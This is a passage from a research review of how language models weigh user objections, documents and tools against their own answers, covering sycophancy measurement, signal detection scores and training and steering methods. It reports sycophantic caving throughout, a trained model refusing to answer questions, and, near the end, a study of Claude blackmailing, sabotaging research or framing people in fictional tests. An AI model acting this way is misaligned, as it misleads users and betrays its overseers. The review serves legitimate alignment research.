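Another test suggests why steering affected both caving and correction. Lee trained a probe to distinguish the wrong answers a model kept from the wrong answers it corrected. When replies were short, this probe also helped predict which right answers the model would abandon. When replies were long, the probe didn't improve predictions beyond what the model's own confidence already provided. A general tendency to change answers seems to drive both caving and correction when a model can't finish its reasoning, but not when it can. The Qwen models answered without any reasoning in the steering tests, so steering might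 work differently with full replies.

The study has other limits. The models were small and compressed to run on a laptop, all the questions were multiple choice, and every user made the same objection. Lee also generated only the model's most likely reply to each challenge. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that would cave in 20% of its replies to a question can then appear never to cave on it. That study sampled 20 replies to each question instead.

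### Separating judgment from readiness to change

The change in accuracy doesn't measure judgment either. OLMo gained 2.2 points on MMLU and lost 1.2 on ARC, yet on ARC it abandoned a smaller share of its right answers and corrected a larger share of its wrong ones. Its accuracy fell on ARC because it started with more right answers to lose.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sounds or lights, offers a better measure. Someone who reports every faint sound may have sharp hearing or may just say yes a lot. The theory separates sensitivity, the ability to tell when a signal is present, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a person needs before reporting one. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to a model's decision to use a tool. On one test, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same accuracy,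 but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi often called it unnecessarily.

For self-trust, the signal is a mistake in the model's first answer. Let H be the share of wrong answers the model corrects and F the share of right answers it abandons. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 16% becomes about −1 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that changes right and wrong answers at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whatever that rate is. A model with a higher criterion is less ready to change its answers.

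Lee doesn't report d′, but we can calculate it from the published rates. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU with short replies, z(0.123) is −1.16 and z(0.084) is −1.38, so d′ is about 0.2. With long replies, z(0.432) is −0.17 and z(0.136) is −1.10, so d′ is about 0.9. The criterion fell from 1.3 to 0.6. Room to reason made the model much better at identifying which answers to change, and more likely to change answers overall.

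The formulas can also estimate what would happen if a developer made this model firmer without improving its judgment. With long replies, lowering the caving rate from 13.6% to 5% would also lower the correction rate from 43% to about 24%, and the gain from a challenge would shrink from 5.7 points to 4.7. No other criterion would have raised the gain by more than about a tenth of a point. With short replies, the model should hardly ever have changed its answer. How firm a model should be therefore depends on whether it has room in its reply to check its answer.

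These calculations assume that the evidence of a mistake follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers. They also don't count it as a success when a model rightly doubts a wrong answer but then picks another wrong one. A model that never changes its answers has no measurable d′, since its behaviour doesn't show whether it can recognise a mistake.

A high correction rate can be as misleading as a low caving rate. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) spent three turns trying to persuade models to change their answers, arguing for the right answer if the model had been wrong and for a wrong one if it had been right. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 98.7% of its mistakes but also abandoned 96.7% of its right answers, giving a d′ of only 0.4. GPT-4o corrected fewer of its mistakes (85.3%) but abandoned only 51.1% of its right answers, giving a d′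 of 1.0. In *SycoBench-600*, Sinha (2026) likewise found in seven assistants that willingness to change an answer doesn't by itself make a model selective about when to change it.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, found a similar pattern when 23 open models saw answers from other AI models. They tested five ways of prompting models to resist wrong answers when answering immediately. The methods that worked also made models less likely to accept right answers. On MMLU, for example, the strongest earlier method raised the share of right answers that models kept by 7.9 points but lowered the share of corrections they accepted by 15.3 points. Asking models to reason first improved these figures by 7.2 and 9.6 points, respectively, on subjects where they could reliably work out the answer. In signal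 detection terms, the prompts for immediate answers mostly moved the criterion, while reasoning raised sensitivity.

### What a full test would include

A test of self-trust should vary at least five things.

| What varies | Versions | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | Right or wrong | A model that never changes gets a perfect score |
| Claim | Names the right answer, a wrong answer or none | A model that follows every claim looks open to correction |
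| Source's accuracy | For example 50%, 70% or 90% | Good judgment looks the same as a fixed habit |
| Kind of source | User, document or tool | Resistance to users passes for resistance to everything |
| Objection | Present or deleted | Ordinary changes of answer count as caving |

When a model's first answer is wrong, testers need to respond with false claims as well as true ones, because the model can move from one mistake to another. They also need to separate objections that name an answer from those that don't. Gupta and colleagues found that naming an answer made models 14 to 50 percentage points more likely to end up with the answer the user had in mind. In Huang and Zhang's tests on moral questions, the ranking of models by how much they moved when a user stated the opposite view had a correlation of about zero with their ranking when the user objected without stating a view.

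The tester should record the model's confidence before anyone objects, preferably by sampling several answers. Otherwise lucky guesses will count as knowledge. Hussain and Nielbo found that four dissenters who agreed with one another overturned 14.7% of the correct MMLU answers that a model had already kept against one dissenting model, and 73.4% of the other correct answers.

A tester who knows the model's starting confidence and the source's reliability can compare each change in confidence with the change the odds rule gives. If a source that is right 70% of the time contradicts a yes-or-no answer held at 80%, confidence should fall to 63%. If it falls to 50%, the model has moved its odds 1.6 times as far as it should have on a logarithmic scale. A ratio below 1 would mean the model gave the source too little weight. The tester must first correct the starting confidence for poor calibration,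 or an error in the model's first estimate will be mistaken for an error in its response to the source.

Such a test is large but feasible. Three kinds of source at three levels of accuracy make nine combinations. With 1,000 questions per combination and 20 sampled replies per question, the tester would need 180,000 replies, fewer than the roughly 760,000 that Huang and Zhang collected.

### Scoring by evidence or by outcome

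Shapira and colleagues judge a change of answer by the evidence available at the time. Scoring by outcome is easier, since nobody has to decide how much weight a professor's word or a search result deserves, but the two methods can give very different results. In Shapira and colleagues' test of stated accuracy, even the source described as 90% accurate always named a wrong option, so a model that sensibly followed it would have scored worse by outcome than one that ignored it.

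Testers can remove most of this conflict by making the source's stated accuracy true. Suppose a model is right on 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and an independent source really is right on 900. They will disagree on 260 questions, and the source will be right on 180 of those. If the model has no other information, its best policy is to switch to the source's answer whenever they disagree. An outcome score will then record 80 caves and 180 corrections. The tester can compare the model's total with the best possible total, without treating each cave as an error of judgment.

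A good test result applies only to a similar mix of right and wrong objections. If nearly all the objections in a test are wrong, a stubborn model will do well, but it may do badly with users who object only after checking. Developers therefore need to estimate how often real users are right when they object.

For questions with no answer key, *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's confidence with its own estimates. The model estimates how likely an outcome is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't happen. Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence the model should have after seeing the evidence. *BASIL* compares this with the confidence the model states on its own, after hearing a third party's opinion and after hearing the user's. All six models compared moved further towards the opinion when it came from the user instead of the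 third party.

This method measures consistency, so a model could get a perfect score while badly misjudging how strong the evidence is. The target also leaves out the user's opinion, so a model can lose marks for giving that opinion the weight it deserves. When models had moved too little on the evidence, the user's opinion often happened to move them closer to the target.

### How far existing tests go

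Several tests meet some of these conditions, but none meets them all.

| Test | First answers | Claims | Sources | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Right and wrong | True and false | Users | Answer key |
| Hussain and Nielbo | Right and wrong | True and false | Other AI models | Answer key |
| Huang and Zhang, arithmetic | Right and wrong | True, false or none | Users | Answer key, and the same conversation without the objection |
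| Atwell and colleagues | No answer key | Opinions | Users and third parties | Bayes' theorem with the model's own estimates |
| Shapira and colleagues | Right and wrong | True and false | Users, third parties, experts, reference works and tools | Answer key |

A test can challenge both right and wrong first answers and still not measure whether a model rejects false evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* challenges right answers with a user's unsupported false claim and wrong answers with true evidence. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 61% of its mistakes when the evidence came as a reference note and 54% when the user stated the same content as a belief, so the test detects some effect of the source. But because the evidence is always true, a model that believed every note it read would do very well.

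*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions they first answer correctly. It puts each question in six versions, including one in which the user names one wrong answer and a document supports another. The test counts the document's answer as correct even when the researchers have altered the document to make it false, so a model that keeps its right answer is scored as stubborn. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with corrupted tools, a model that did the same thing passed. Either standard can be right, depending on the instructions, but a developer who combined the two scores would be rewarding opposite behaviour.

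Shapira and colleagues cover the widest range of sources, but they report how often models adopted a claim, not how much each claim should have influenced them. Kumaran and colleagues' experiment on city latitudes addresses this by comparing models with an ideal reasoner, but its only source is another language model, and its results don't separate right first answers from wrong ones. A test would meet most of the conditions if it made the same comparison across the wider range of sources and used claims that were right as often as the prompt said.

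## Can the right level of self-trust be trained?

Developers can easily train a model to stick to its answers more often. Training it to tell good objections from bad ones is harder, because the examples have to include both kinds. The results of the main methods depend heavily on which objections the training data includes.

### How preference training can reward agreement

In preference training, raters choose which of two replies they prefer. Developers train a reward model to score replies in a way that predicts these choices, then train the assistant to write replies that score highly. Suppose one reply agrees with a user's false claim and the other corrects it. If raters, who don't always know the right answer, choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time, the reward model will score agreement higher.

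Further training can turn this slight preference into a strong habit. A standard reward model sets the difference between two scores, d, to the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one reply, which here is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original assistant. With a penalty of strength β, the assistant earns most by multiplying its original odds of agreeing by

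e^(d/β)

When β is 0.1, a common setting, this factor is about 58, so an assistant that was equally likely to agree or disagree would end up agreeing 98% of the time. But the outcome depends on what the raters reward, and preference training made Tülu 3, an open model, give in less.

Training a model to follow instructions can also make it more likely to agree with users. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM models on questions about politics, philosophy and language research that had no correct answer. After instruction training, the smallest model repeated the user's opinion 26% more often. The researchers suggest that the training examples didn't distinguish users' opinions from their instructions, so the model followed both.

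### Teaching a model to ignore opinions

Wei and colleagues then tried to correct this with artificial examples. They turned labelled data from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. In each example, an invented professor agreed or disagreed with the claim regardless of its truth, and the model had to judge whether the claim was true.

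The researchers first tested each model on the claims without the opinions and removed the claims it got wrong. They reasoned that a model can't learn to prefer the truth to a user's opinion if it doesn't know the truth. A 62-billion-parameter model later performed almost perfectly with this filter and erratically without it.

The main test used 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before training, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all of the sums when no user gave an opinion, but tended to accept them when a user endorsed them. After training, the larger models rejected nearly all of them in both cases, although the training examples contained no arithmetic. The smallest model began accepting every sum. On the questions without correct answers, the models repeated users' opinions 5% to 10% less often.

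An opinion unrelated to the truth has a likelihood ratio of 1, so these examples rightly taught the models to ignore it. Real users' opinions are usually more informative. The filter made the problem worse by removing every example in which the user could have known something the model didn't. The test on sums couldn't detect any harm, because a model that rejected every claim it saw would have scored 100%.

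### Training on good and bad persuasion

If every objection in training is false, a model can get a perfect score by never changing its answer, so it may learn to reject objections without examining them. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) tested this by training some models only to resist false claims and others to also accept true ones.

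The examples came from two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, discussing trivia questions for up to four turns. Each model first answered alone, because the second to answer would otherwise tend to copy the first. At each later turn, a model wrote several replies. It appealed to logic, emotion or its own credibility when persuading, and followed an instruction to be either receptive or resistant when listening. The discussion then continued separately from each reply, forming a tree.

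The researchers scored each reply by what followed from it:

score of a reply = 1 if its answer is right, otherwise 0, plus the scores of all the direct responses to it

If a model replied only "I disagree" and this led to two right answers, the reply would score 2. The researchers then compared alternative replies to the same message and trained models to favour the higher-scoring one, which sometimes defended a right answer and sometimes gave up a wrong one. Examples of resistance were more common, so the researchers discarded some to balance the two kinds.

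In half of the test dialogues, someone challenged a right answer with a wrong one, and in the other half, a wrong answer with the right one. We can calculate the sensitivity, d′, from the published rates.

| Model | Training | Right answers kept | Corrections accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 25.3% | 65.6% | −0.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% | −0.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Both | 53.0% | 59.2% | 0.3 |
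| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | 61.7% | 60.2% | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | −1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 1.3 |

Training the two small models only to resist persuasion made them much firmer but slightly worse at telling which answers to change. Training on both kinds of persuasion raised d′ by 0.6 to 0.9 in all three models. These results bear directly on self-trust, but the test dialogues came from the same process as the training dialogues, so a model was often defending an answer that another model had written.

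Training a model only to resist persuasion can lower its accuracy before any user challenges it, and a test that measured only the drop after a challenge would miss this. When a user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the original 70B model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40%. The version trained only to resist lost just 0.4 percentage points, but it had started at 44% because some training runs had taught it to refuse to answer questions. The version trained both to resist and to accept persuasion stayed at 73%.

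Balanced training also helped when the 70B model discussed questions with the untrained 8B model. Without this training, the pair's accuracy was 8.7 points lower when the larger model answered first than when the smaller one did, because the larger model was then the first to receive a contrary answer and often switched to it. Balanced training largely removed this difference.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how the trained 8B model decided when to change its answer. They could predict its decision 96% of the time from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference.

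Comparing the two answers this way works when a model can recognise a right answer that it failed to recall. It doesn't work for a finance minister appointed after the training cutoff, because the model will still give the old name a higher probability. The training dialogues also didn't include a record of how often each speaker was right, so a model couldn't learn from them to trust reliable sources more.

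### Balancing stored knowledge and documents

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) applies a similar approach to documents through a method called Knowledgeable-R1. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers given a question and a document, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. If a misleading document makes every answer wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the question.

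Knowledgeable-R1 also has the model answer without the document. It then puts both sets of answers in one pool and gives each answer from memory an advantage of

(R − m)/s

where R is its reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the pool. Suppose all four answers written with the document are wrong and three of the four from memory are right. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each right answer from memory has an advantage of about 1.3. Training then makes the model more likely to give that answer even with the misleading document in the prompt. If the document is right and memory is wrong, the comparison favours the document.

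Documents are usually helpful, so this comparison alone could still teach a model to neglect its memory. To prevent this, the method reduces the penalty for wrong answers from memory, in some cases to a hundredth of its normal size. On one dataset, the penalty fell that low within eight training steps. The method still rewards good answers from memory in full, so it treats memory and documents unequally.

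The researchers trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect passages. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on one set of questions, split by whether the model could answer without the passage and whether the passage was correct.

| Answer from memory | Passage | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| Right | Wrong | 46.5% | 79.6% |
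| Wrong | Right | 72.2% | 69.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10.4% | 22.6% |

When the passage was wrong, the share of right answers the model kept rose by 33 percentage points, while the share of corrections it accepted fell by only 3 points. Its d′ rose from 0.5 to 1.3, so it had become better at telling right passages from wrong ones, as well as more likely to keep its own answers. The gain was much smaller on a set of simpler questions, where the share of right answers it kept rose from 62.5% to 66.0%.

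When the passages were correct, Knowledgeable-R1 was always more accurate than the same model before training. But in four of six comparisons, it was less accurate than a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, by up to 4.3 points. A developer whose documents are nearly always right might reasonably prefer the ordinary method.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning usually gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so a model loses nothing by guessing and gains nothing by admitting doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to state their confidence with each answer and subtracted the squared error of that confidence from the reward:

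reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model's answer is 70% likely to be right. If it states 70%, it earns 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 when it is right and −0.7² = −0.49 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.49. If it states 100%, it earns 1 or −1, for an average of 0.40. Stating 50% would earn 0.45. If the chance of being right is p, the average reward is

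p² − (q − p)²

The first term is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting the true probability that it is right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. If training scored only confidence, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and lose nothing, while an honest model that was right 70% of the time would lose 0.21 points on average. Damani and colleagues warn that some earlier methods gave models an incentive to do this. Their reward also avoids the problem with rewarding a model for agreeing with its self-assessment, because it compares the model's confidence with the correct answer.

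The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have reason for doubt. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | Similar questions: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
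|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Confidence-scoring reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On similar questions, the new reward almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

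On the other datasets, ordinary training made calibration worse, while the confidence-scoring reward halved the original error. But with an error of 0.21, a model that followed the odds rule would still keep some answers it should give up. An AUROC of 0.68 is also too low to justify refusing a plausible correction.

The model answered alone in these experiments, so the results cover its confidence before a disagreement but not its response to one. The same reward could in principle train that response too. A model that is 80% confident in a yes-or-no answer should drop to 63% when an independent source that is right 70% of the time contradicts it. Its average reward would be 0.40 if it stated 63% and 0.37 if it stayed at 80%. If the source were right 90% of the time, the model could average 0.48 by switching answers but at most 0.09 by keeping its own. Developers would still have to test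 whether models trained this way could judge sources they hadn't met before.

### Steering away from agreement

Developers can also steer a model without training it further. In Lee's experiments, steering reduced how often models caved to users who were wrong, but also how often they accepted correction from users who were right. It is unclear whether other kinds of steering can reduce caving without this side effect.

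*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested this by presenting Llama 3 8B with both sides of 25 topics. For example, the user said in one conversation that cats were better than dogs, and in another that dogs were better. A model that agrees with both is probably following the user. The topics also included settled facts, such as whether the Earth is flat or round. Buchan prompted the model to reply as a friend in a casual conversation.

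Buchan averaged the model's internal states before it agreed and before it disagreed, then steered the model by adding the difference between the two averages to its states. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, agreement fell by 89%, from a rate of 93%. Agreement with true statements also fell, by 14% in one comparison and 20% in another. The model became less likely to say that the Earth is round or that vaccines don't cause autism.

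The steering therefore preserved most of the warranted agreement, at least in casual conversation. The more readily the model had agreed with both sides of a topic, the more its agreement fell, and this also held on 12 new topics (correlation 0.84). But when the prompt asked directly whether the model agreed with a statement, the model rarely agreed with both sides even without steering. In that setting, steering at half the strength reduced agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%. A developer who left steering on for every conversation would therefore do harm in cases where there was almost no sycophancy to remove.

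Buchan found that the model's internal states differed between the two kinds of agreement, but the steering pattern overlapped with both about equally. Steering smaller components might separate the two kinds better. The experiment covers one small model, and the same method barely worked on Mistral 7B, where agreement with both sides fell only from 96% to 85%.

In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) wanted each increase in steering strength to reduce sycophancy a little further. They compared a model's internal states in 200 pairs of prompts. In every prompt, the user endorsed an option that the model hadn't chosen, and the prompt ended by giving A as the answer. A was the user's option in one prompt of each pair and the model's own earlier choice in the other.

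The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most, to identify 100 to 150 directions that captured the differences between the pairs. While the model runs, the method multiplies the part of the model's internal state along these directions by β² and the rest by β. When β is 1.2, for example, the first part grows by 44% and the rest by 20%. Values of β below 1 make the model more sycophantic.

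In tests of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the best settings reduced sycophantic answers by an average of 15.4%. The dial was also fairly predictable, with a correlation of 0.92 between its setting and how often the model gave the honest answer. The correlation averaged about zero for the four other methods.

When Chen and colleagues built the pairs, they treated the option a model had chosen before hearing the user's opinion as the honest one, whether or not it was correct. In the main tests, they counted choosing the option the user suggested as sycophancy. One further test used stories whose narrators were at fault but claimed to be innocent, so a model that disagreed with everyone would have done well. They warn that too much steering could make a model reject valid opinions, but we can't tell from these scores when that happens. Steering controls how firm a model is, which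 is useful to a developer who knows how firm it should be, but there is no evidence that it improves the model's judgment.

### Does the training carry over?

A model will meet objections that its developers never thought to include in training, and there is some direct evidence that training can help with these too. The models that learned from claims about text also stopped accepting false sums. After training on both kinds of persuasion in trivia discussions, Llama 3.1 70B adopted misinformation on other sets of questions 23% of the time, down from 61%.

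Those tests changed the questions, but the challenge still came from someone in a conversation. There is much less evidence that training carries over from users to documents or tools. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, instructions that mentioned only users also made models less willing to follow credible sources. A general reluctance to change answers may therefore carry over to new settings more easily than good judgment does. In Yang and colleagues' tests, even training on corrupted search results did little to help models resist other corrupted search results.

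*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would blackmail people, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime when this would serve its goals in a fictional scenario. This measured the model's conduct, not how it weighs evidence, so the results can only suggest by analogy what might happen with self-trust.

Training on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test, in which the assistant behaved well, reduced misconduct on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, misconduct fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples brought it to about 1%. But training on scenarios similar to the test didn't reduce misconduct in separate audits, so the improvement mostly didn't generalize.

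Training on a very different set of examples worked better. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. This training reduced misconduct on the original test just as much with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did best in the audits. The result depended on the quality of the reasoning. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, misconduct rose to 19%.

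If self-trust works in a similar way, thousands of examples where a user insists that 17 × 24 is 418 may teach a model little about how to treat a doubtful search result. Developers could instead train on conversations where the assistant helps someone decide between conflicting sources. For example, a user's old reference book and a recent news report might name different finance ministers, and the assistant would explain why the date matters more than the book's general reliability. Developers would then have to test whether the lesson carries over to the model's own disagreements, including ones where its first answer was right and the newer source was wrong.
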